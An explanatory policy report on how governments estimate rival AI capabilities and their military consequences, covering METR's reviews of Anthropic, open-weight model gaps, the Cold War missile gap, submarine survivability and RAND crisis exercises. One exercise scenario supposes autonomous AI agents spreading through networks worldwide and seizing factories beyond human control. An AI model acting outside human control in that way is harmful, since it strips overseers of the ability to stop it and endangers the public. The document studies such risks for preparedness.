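METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show how much a reviewer's access can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions. For the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks.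 They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The better access produced a stronger assessment, but Anthropic's redactions make it harder for outsiders to check. The company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is reasonable, and a defence ministry might share it, but readers cannot tell whether the company also gained from hiding a particular item. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A government that buys or tests models should ask for the same right before the work starts.

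Outside reviewers with access to private data can also reach a different conclusion from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Estimates of AI progress also depend on which data are used. On Anthropic's own index of ability, METR found that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, Bot Mutiny reported. An official who had seen only the company's index would not have known about the difference. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely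 to benchmarks.

### Measuring a rival

Governments can learn most easily about a rival's systems from the models it publishes. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found it to be the best model from any Chinese developer at that time but still behind the leading American ones. Once a company releases a model's weights, testers can run it on their own machines as often as they like, without asking the developer or revealing what interests them. In that respect, the US government can study a Chinese open-weight model more freely than a closed American one. But a published model shows only the minimum a rival can do, because its developer may be using something better in private.

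Chip supply helps to set a maximum. The number of operations that a developer can use to train a model is roughly

number of chips × operations per chip per second × share of time in use × seconds of training

Suppose a company has 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. If it trains a model for 100 days at 40% of the chips' full speed, it performs about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. If smuggling and rented machines abroad mean the company could have anywhere from 30,000 to 100,000 chips, the range is 1.0 to 3.5 × 10^26. An analyst can compare this range with the number of operations used to train known models. The comparison becomes less useful as developers learn to train more capable models with the same chips, and a country's chips may be serving customers instead of training models.

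Procurement records show what an army is trying to buy. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found 343 contracts for AI equipment among some 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. It estimated that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the Pentagon. Such records omit secret contracts, and a contract does not prove that the equipment works. Military journals are also unreliable evidence of what an army can do, because officers use them to argue for ideas that their superiors may never adopt, and sometimes to describe what they think the other side is doing.

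Governments therefore have to rely on secret intelligence to learn about unreleased models, classified units and hidden data centres. Satellites can photograph power lines and cooling equipment, and an intercepted message or a well-placed source may reveal what a model can do. Only these methods could answer Senator Banks's question about secret training in China. They are also the hardest for outsiders to check, and a rival that knows about them can try to deceive the governments using them.

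### The open-weight gap

Analysts often measure how far Chinese models lag in months. They usually take the best open-weight model, most often a Chinese one, and count back to when a closed model first did equally well. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, put the overall gap at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's study for Epoch AI, found a gap about twice as long for cyber ability. AISI's most recent comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026), implies a gap of four or five months, because Mythos 5 came out in June, Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

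| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the analysts compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Combined index of cyber tests | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | About 3 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | 4–5 months |

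These figures conflict less than they seem. Open-weight models may be further behind in cyber attack than in general ability. Barry also made the estimate before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were available, so part of the difference from Raschka's figure probably comes from the newer model. AISI considers the gap broadly unchanged since July.

A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability unless the reader knows how fast the leading models are improving. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months behind has a horizon a little over half as long as the leader's. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, its horizon would be about three quarters as long.

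The estimates exclude unreleased models and mostly use release dates, but American and Chinese companies may hold models back for different lengths of time. If American companies keep their best models private for longer, the gap between the two countries' best models is wider than the gap between their released ones. China also has closed models, and some open-weight models are American. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

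The military gap between two countries can differ from the gap between their best AI models. An army with a slightly worse model could still have more chips to run it on, better data about its targets or more practice in using it. An army could also be using a two-year-old model because its procurement office has not approved a newer one.

The open-weight figures are better suited to estimating how long network owners have to prepare their defences before anyone can download models as capable as those only a few companies control today. AISI uses them this way, and in its December comparison it put the warning time at less than half a year, which is far too short to design and build most protections from scratch.

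### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet Union's missile force. The Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In August 1958 the agencies judged in a joint assessment, National Intelligence Estimate 11-5-58, that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in service in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. In February 1960 the agencies lowered their estimate, but still expected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. Later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union had about four.

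The analysts had seen the tests and heard the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boast about mass production, but they had little evidence of missiles in the field. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of Soviet territory, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Analysts filled the gaps by estimating what Soviet factories could produce. The factories probably could have built far more missiles than they did, but the first model was huge and awkward to launch, and Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better one. When the US defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress in early 1960 that the newest estimate reflected what the Soviets would probably build, critics accused the administration of playing down the danger.

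President Eisenhower doubted the alarm and resisted the largest spending requests, though after Sputnik his administration asked for more money for missiles, warning systems and bomber bases. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there seemed to be no gap. In March Kennedy still asked Congress for money to raise the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The mistaken estimate was only one cause of the build-up, since the Air Force had wanted even more missiles and tension over Berlin was rising, but the build-up continued after its original justification had gone.

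New evidence settled the question within about a year. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By the summer of 1961 further satellites had covered most of the suspected missile sites, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had reported that the programme was small. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers for the long-range missiles that American politicians were arguing about. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50. The same photographs supported the agencies' high estimate of medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America.

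Officials who estimate a rival's AI can make the same mistake with chips. "China has enough chips to train a model as good as America's best" is a statement about capacity, like the 500 missiles. Whether a Chinese company has trained such a model and whether the armed forces use it are separate questions. Officials should give a number, a date and the evidence for each claim, and disclose when the only evidence of military use is a speech or a journal article.

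Analysts should also write down what they would expect to see if the estimate were true, and then look for it. Hundreds of missiles would have needed launch sites, and the U-2 photographs did not show them. A secret training run on 100,000 chips would need a lot of electricity and cooling. If satellites cover the likely sites and find nothing, analysts should lower the estimate, though they should barely change it if the satellites have covered only a fifth of the sites.

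Analysts should print dissenting figures beside their main estimate and identify who produced them. During the Cold War, the U.S. Air Force, which wanted more missiles, consistently gave high figures for Soviet ones, while the Army and Navy argued for lower figures. AI companies that seek government contracts or lighter regulation have similar reasons to describe China as close behind. An agency that has promised its minister a comfortable lead has an incentive to describe rivals as far behind. A reader who knows about these incentives can ask for evidence from someone with less at stake, though the incentives alone do not prove that a figure is wrong.

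Analysts who correct an overestimate of a rival can then underestimate it. During the 1960s, American estimates of future Soviet missile numbers were often too low, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Analysts who have just learned that a rival is weaker than they thought should keep checking whether it is catching up.

A mistaken estimate of a rival's AI will be harder to correct than the missile gap was. Satellite images can show how many launchers a country has, but not how capable a model is or whether finished weights have been copied to another building. Evidence also goes out of date faster. Kimi K3 was Moonshot AI's newest model when the British and American institutes tested it in July, and by October the company had released a better one. Analysts estimating China's cyber capability in December 2026 could safely claim that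 a downloadable Chinese model matches the best closed models of June on three test ranges. They would need separate evidence for claims about unreleased models or what the People's Liberation Army can do with them. The estimate would also need a date by which someone must review it.

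## Working out what the capabilities would change in war

Analysts cannot predict who would win a battle from an AI model's test scores alone. They also have to work out what the armed forces could build with the model, how well they would use it, and how the enemy would respond. The Pentagon's traditional method for such questions is net assessment, in which analysts look for shifts in the advantage between two sides.

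"Net" means roughly what it does in accounting. If a new sensor finds twice as many submarines, that is a gross gain. The net gain is what remains after the enemy has bought decoys and moved its patrol areas. There is no official recipe, but an assessment usually goes through these steps:

1. Analysts choose one competition, such as hiding and finding submarines, and write down what each side is trying to achieve.
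2. They compare the forces as they would actually fight, which means looking at training, geography and command as well as counting weapons.
3. They extend the trends over ten or twenty years and look for differences that favour one side.
4. They work out how each side would respond to the other, over several rounds.
5. They state where the advantage is moving, which assumptions the answer depends on, and what evidence would show that an assumption is wrong.

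### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

Andrew Marshall developed the method at the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which he led from its creation in 1973 until 2015. He sent findings straight to the department's leaders so that other offices could not block or soften them, according to *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. In the 1990s, when few people in Washington saw China as a future threat, the office concluded that the country was trying to overturn the American-led order. Defenders often cite this success, but outsiders cannot easily count the office's mistakes because many of its studies are secret.

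The office had about a dozen staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, roughly 0.002% of the Pentagon's budget, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025). Critics complained that it focused on distant threats and neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Senator Chuck Grassley called it "wasteful and ineffective".

On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close the Office of Net Assessment, reassign its staff and cancel its contracts, according to a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2025). He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office around new priorities. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, warned that the closure would make the Pentagon more likely to misjudge China. RSIS also thought politics was part of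 the reason for the closure, citing a Pentagon social media account that had accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax".

Hegseth restored the office that October, but with a lower rank and a smaller budget. In June 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) still listed Net Assessment among its "Former and Disestablished Positions", so the director's post may not have regained its old standing. The Pentagon's AI steering committee can therefore get less help from specialists than it could have two years earlier.

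### Could AI endanger missile submarines?

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), points out that three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines being hard to find. To attack without fearing retaliation from the sea, a rival would have to destroy all of a country's submarines at once, including every boat on patrol, because any survivor could retaliate. Britain normally has one boat on patrol and no other nuclear missiles. The United States has several boats at sea, plus bombers and land-based missiles.

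AI could help the attacker by speeding up research on sensors. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, can be used to detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a steel hull causes. Today's superconductors need extreme cooling, which makes it hard to deploy such sensors widely. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for ones that work at higher temperatures, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. Even with one, the attacker would need all of the following to be true:

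| Step | Assumption | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI helps to find a much better way of detecting submarines | Nobody has confirmed one |
| Sensor | It works at long range in real seas | The signal fades quickly with distance |
| Network | The attacker can build and place enough sensors | This takes ships, power and years of work |
| Tracking | Computers can follow every submarine at once | False alarms and decoys |
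| Attack | Weapons arrive before any submarine can fire | Submarines keep moving |
| Response | The defender does not adapt in time | A large network is hard to hide |
| Decision | A leader trusts the plan | Nobody can test it in full |

An analyst who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, would give the whole chain a 21% chance. But multiplying the chances this way can make almost any danger look small, since the attacker may find a route that skips some steps.

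A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of distance. Doubling the detection range therefore requires a sensor eight times as sensitive, and increasing it tenfold requires one a thousand times as sensitive. Noise from the sea and the Earth's own field makes detection harder still. AI can already help to separate a submarine from this noise. Suppose an attacker divides an area containing ten submarines into a million patches. If its system detects nine of them but also raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 empty patches, about 100 of its 109 contacts will be false. If better AI cuts the false alarms to ten, nearly half the contacts will be real. The defender could undo much of this gain by releasing 100 convincing decoys.

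The attacker also has to keep track of any submarine it finds. An hour after detection, a submarine travelling at five knots could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square nautical miles. After ten hours, the area is about 7,900 square nautical miles.

Even a very good attack would probably miss at least one boat. If an attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each of ten boats, the chance of sinking all ten is only 35%. If the chance per boat is 99%, the chance of sinking all ten is 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk that at least one survives to fire its nuclear missiles.

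These figures assume that each boat's fate is independent of the others', but a scientific breakthrough could make that assumption false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker has a method that works 99% of the time against each boat, and a 90% chance that it has no working method. The chance of losing all ten boats is then about 9%. An analyst who treated the boats as independent, each with a risk of about 10%, would calculate a chance of one in ten billion. Extra submarines offer little protection against a weakness they all share, which is a good reason to keep bombers and land-based missiles as well.

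Cyber operations are more likely to help an attacker find submarines or delay their orders than to disable them directly. Stolen maintenance schedules could reveal which submarines are in port, and stolen designs could show what they sound like. An attacker that blocked communications would have to sink the submarines before the defender restored contact. Governments can also prepare for a loss of contact. British prime ministers, for example, write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government.

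James Fearon, a political scientist, makes the broader case against a disarming strike in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation. Fearon doubts that even AI far beyond human ability could reliably estimate the odds of success. The target could also isolate its command networks more strictly, add decoys or move its submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior, where enemy forces could not hunt them.

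On this evidence, AI is unlikely to let any country disarm the United States in the 2030s. Britain has a smaller margin of safety because an attacker might have to find only one submarine at sea. A rival could keep a laboratory discovery secret, but it would struggle to hide the factories and ships needed to spread sensors across an ocean, so intelligence agencies should look for those.

### Five problems to check a plan against

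Planners also need a way to notice questions they have not asked, because a net assessment of submarines, for example, will not reveal that terrorists are using AI to make a pathogen. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, presents a list of problems from RAND for judging whether a defence strategy deals with AGI. The last column below adds a question a reviewer could ask about each problem.

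| Problem | What could happen | Question for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A sudden advance gives its first user a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that prevents retaliation | What would still work after one such surprise? |
| Systemic shifts | Widespread use changes the balance between hiding and finding, or between precision and mass | Which forces would lose their value? |
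| Empowered non-experts | AI guides unskilled people through making dangerous weapons | Does the plan cover attackers other than states? |
| Artificial entities | An AI system acts outside human control | Who would notice, and who could stop it? |
| Instability | The race for AGI, or fear of losing it, leads to war | How will rivals interpret our preparations? |

The submarine question belongs under wonder weapons, but the defender could also cause instability by how it responds, for example by hiding nuclear weapons near an enemy's coast. The list does not rank the problems, so officials could assess every one and still spend all their money on one. Fearon considers the first two too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack, and wants more attention to non-experts with dangerous weapons and, to some extent, to instability.

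Experts also disagree about whether faster AI progress would reduce instability. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which countries cannot tell what capabilities their rivals have, so faster and more open progress could help. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety.

### When science moves faster than weapons programmes

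Much of the argument that submarines would survive depends on the defender having time to respond. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, that AI could take that time away.

Defence planning, in their account, has relied on a country's defences keeping pace with science and technology, which determine what an adversary could use against them. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the US Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years. Such schedules make sense if planners can roughly predict how far science will have advanced by the time the weapon is in service, which they can no longer do if AI speeds up science much more than procurement.

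AI could also make it much cheaper to search for breakthroughs. A team of six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, costs about $1.4 million a year and might come up with one promising idea for breaking a code. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents each, the AI ideas could be almost five million times less likely to succeed and still be equally good value. This only works when ideas are cheap to check. It suits codebreaking, and AI found new weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026. It suits submarine detection much less, because someone has to take the sensor to sea to test it.

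They conclude that America's existing weapons programmes are not enough to protect it, and that the only way to learn what rivals might discover is to run similar searches. They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science" with enough computing power to run them, and closer work with AI companies. They would also prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, though they accept that this could start an arms race. They also worry that deterrence could fail if the victim cannot tell who attacked, if a crisis escalates too quickly, or if the attacker is an AI system that nobody controls. National laboratories such as Los Alamos would probably get much of the money for such a programme, so they are not neutral judges of whether the country needs it.

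Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority. They gave three civilian examples as evidence that science is speeding up.

Protein folding is the strongest example. In an international contest to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the most complex ones rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016, or 0.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, scientists would not have matched the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. The organisers use structures that nobody has published yet, so entrants cannot look up the answers. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and few military problems have so much good data.

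In weather forecasting, a model called FourCastNet ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, hardware would take about 23 years to improve that much, so Generous and colleagues give 2045 as the date when faster hardware alone would have achieved it. However, a faster forecast is not necessarily a better one. FourCastNet also learned from decades of weather records. Nuclear weapons designers who wanted a similar speed-up would have less data to learn from, because the United States has not held an explosive nuclear test since 1992.

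The materials example is the weakest. AI predicted almost 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken 160 years to find at the previous rate of 2,500 a year. But laboratories had independently made only 736 of them when Google DeepMind published the work in 2023. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Someone designing tank armour would still have to make a promising material, test it and find a way to produce it in bulk.

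All three examples show that AI can advance suddenly where data are plentiful or a computer can check the answer. They do not show that rivals can build new weapons equally fast, because rivals must also procure, test and manufacture them. Sudden advances in AI will probably affect war first through hacking and codebreaking, where an attacker can use a discovery almost immediately.

Pruet and colleagues offer a more dramatic thought experiment. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would advance by a century in the following decade. When the last Columbia-class submarine entered service, the science would already be 50 years beyond what anyone had expected by the time the submarine retired. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed tenfold speedup. If progress only doubled in speed, the field would be ten years ahead of schedule in 2040, which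 designers could more easily plan for. Jason Pruet helped write both papers, so they should not count as two independent warnings.

### Would a short lead be decisive?

Some people expect that a country only months ahead in AI could dominate all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) breaks this view into three steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so the leader improves faster and its lead keeps growing. Its AI then designs new weapons and helps to mass-produce them. Finally, the leader disarms its rivals or forces them to stop their own AI programmes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a lead of months could be decisive, and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons.

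A short lead could become much more valuable. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace. But the leader would also have to keep control of its AI, prevent rivals from stealing it, and build enough weapons before those rivals could react.

Fearon replies that nuclear weapons have changed what military superiority can achieve. He compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore prevail even if its army is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for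 every enemy missile. Fearon answers that a country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs in or send them to ports on underwater drones.

This is a strong argument against conquest of a nuclear power, but it doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. Fearon also concedes that if only one side mastered cyber operations, its conventional attacks could become much stronger, at least for a while. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a government might attack because it fears losing its deterrent, even if the fear is mistaken. Pruet and colleagues think this temptation depends on how abruptly AI's benefits arrive. If they arrive gradually, a country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting, but it has a stronger reason to strike first if it expects the leading country to gain a decisive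 advantage soon.

A country with better models also has to get them into its armed forces. Mitre told the senators that military history suggests adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared the armed forces to a person with a wired jaw at a feast. Officials have to buy the system, connect it to old networks, test it and retrain people. Testing may be getting slower. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the Pentagon's test oversight office had more work than it could handle after staff cuts in 2025.

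Slow adoption protects a country only if its rivals are slow too. Suppose country A is four months ahead in AI but takes 24 months to put a new model into service, while country B takes 12. B's forces will be using an equally good model eight months before A's. Generous and colleagues believe that Chinese AI companies already work closely with China's armed forces, and that the Pentagon makes little use of the most powerful models. If so, America's lead in models may already be worth much less than it seems. AI could itself shorten the delays, for example by rewriting old software so that it works with new systems.

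A third view is that whoever copes best with AI's failures will win. In the July RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares reaching advanced AI to a sprint and using it afterwards to a marathon. Jackson expects accidents to be routine because people are adding unpredictable AI to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. Jackson therefore argues that countries should aim for the largest benefit over time, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

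For example, if AI brings the first country to adopt it ten units of benefit a year and accidents take away four, that country gains six a year. A more resilient country that starts two years later but loses only one unit a year to accidents gains nine. Six years after the first country started, both have gained 36 units, and the second is ahead from then on.

Jackson's argument fails if the leader can use its two years to win a war or secure a permanent lead, so it is a better guide to long competition than to the danger of a sudden attack. But investing in resilience is sensible even for planners who are unsure which to expect. Backup communications, for instance, are useful whether a network fails because of an enemy's AI, the country's own AI or an ordinary power cut.

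### What Chinese military writers expect

Chinese strategists have for years expected AI to transform war. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow, which would push commanders to hand more decisions to machines.

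Chinese experts also see obstacles, many of which concern adoption. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. Some Chinese writers also fear that AI could upset the nuclear balance. Their articles do not prove what China's leaders believe. But if those leaders think American AI will soon find their missiles, they have a reason to build more, even if they are wrong.

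### Evidence from the war with Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir that helps staff find and select targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

This averages one target every 86 seconds, but the average does not show how long anyone spent on each, because many teams work at the same time and planners can prepare target lists years in advance. Large opening attacks are also possible without modern AI. On March 21, 2003, American-led forces flew about 1,700 sorties against Iraq, including some 500 cruise missile launches. Maven's effect on staffing is easier to see. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reported that about 20 people using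 Maven could match the output of a targeting staff of roughly 2,000 in the 2003 war, though that comparison came from exercises, in which mistakes do not kill anyone.

One of the strikes on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. By November 26 the Pentagon had not released its findings.

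Each suspected cause would need a different remedy. If the intelligence was old, a better model would help only if it could get newer evidence and notice that it contradicted the old. If people ignored warnings, the way officers handle them would need to change. If staff trusted the system too much, a more accurate model could make the problem worse, because people check less when a machine is usually right. Speed adds to the danger in every case, because at 1,000 targets a day, even a 1% error rate means ten wrong targets daily.

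The war also gives mixed evidence about how quickly armies adopt AI. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, nine years before using it at this scale. But Maven was reportedly running Claude within about 16 months of November 2024, when Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would offer the model to American defence agencies. Once an army has such a platform, it may be able to install better models much faster than it can buy new weapons.

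Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not match American air power, so the campaign is a poor guide to a war with China. As far as public reports show, AI helped people do familiar work faster but did not design a new weapon or outplan a capable enemy. Its performance therefore gives little evidence about whether a much more capable model could do either. The Pentagon drew fairly conventional lessons from the campaign. Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) reported that the Pentagon asked for more money for the kinds of drones and air defences it had used.

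Even to judge today's AI, analysts would need to compare targets chosen with and without Maven. They would also need to know how long staff spent checking each target, how often they overruled the system, and how many strikes hit the wrong place. The Pentagon is most likely to hold those records.

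## Testing plans in crisis exercises

Net assessments cover the coming years or decades, but officials may have to respond to an AI emergency within hours. In a crisis exercise, people play the officials who would meet in that emergency, while researchers record what the players decide and what they find they are missing. A game can reveal that two sensible responses conflict, or that nobody in the room knows which machines the government could switch off. Its outcome is not a forecast, because a game about a rogue AI gives no evidence that one will appear, and a real cabinet might decide differently.

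### RAND's "Day After" exercises

Researchers used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems for RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. For AGI, RAND's team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, a member of the team. Girven described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session.

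Players need no preparation. In a typical session they act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and agree on advice for the president. Then they get a second briefing, by which point the crisis has usually worsened. At the end the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first decisions.

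### One scenario from briefing to recommendation

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a crisis exercise that began in spring 2025. The players learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems across the United States, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies cannot tell who is responsible.

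All four groups debated who was behind the attack, because the best response could be to mobilise against China or to seek its close cooperation, and a government can hardly do both at once. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players might want China in an international coalition. If the attacker was an AI that nobody controlled, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks.

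The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command networks, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines, but did not know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down. They had no better guide than the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, so they started from that.

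In the second briefing, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they did not communicate. Every group wanted to work with other countries, including China. This would have been much harder for a government that had spent the week mobilising against China. Every group also wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the communication networks it would need to organise any response. Two groups discussed the public's role, and players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspect machines, some of which might be essential for recovery.

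Smith and colleagues combine the results of the four sessions, so readers cannot compare what each group finally advised the president to do.

### What players could not create during a crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a crisis exercise. Players first heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then that an American company claimed to have reached it already and was asking for government support. They had to judge whether to believe either claim. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

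*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercise sessions with 119 participants. The scenario was a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough. The officials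 had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one.

Several needs came up in more than one scenario.

| What players needed | Where it came up | Why it must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to experts who can test AI models and check companies' claims | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Europe | Without them, officials depend on what the developer tells them |
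| A survey of which infrastructure is most exposed | Robot Insurgency, Europe | Officials cannot set priorities without one |
| A way to shut down selected machines | Robot Insurgency | Manufacturers may have to build in physical switches |
| Backup systems and secure communications | Robot Insurgency | The attack may disable the networks needed to set them up |
| Disease surveillance | Viral Uplift | It has to be running when the outbreak starts |
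| Channels for working with other governments | Robot Insurgency, Europe | Negotiations are too slow during a crisis |

These needs require different preparation. Agreeing on a crisis threshold or opening a channel to Beijing mainly takes officials' time. Governments may need new legal powers or contracts to make companies shut down their machines. Backup systems cost far more, and some include items that governments must order years ahead.

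This kind of exercise cannot show which need deserves funding, because players can ask for everything without paying for it. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five sets of plans without costing or ranking them. They propose running the scenario again with players who already have one of the capabilities, such as rapid identification of the attacker, which would be a useful next step. If groups with this capability stop considering a confrontation with China, that is a reason to fund it. If they make the same decisions as before, the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

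### How far to trust the results

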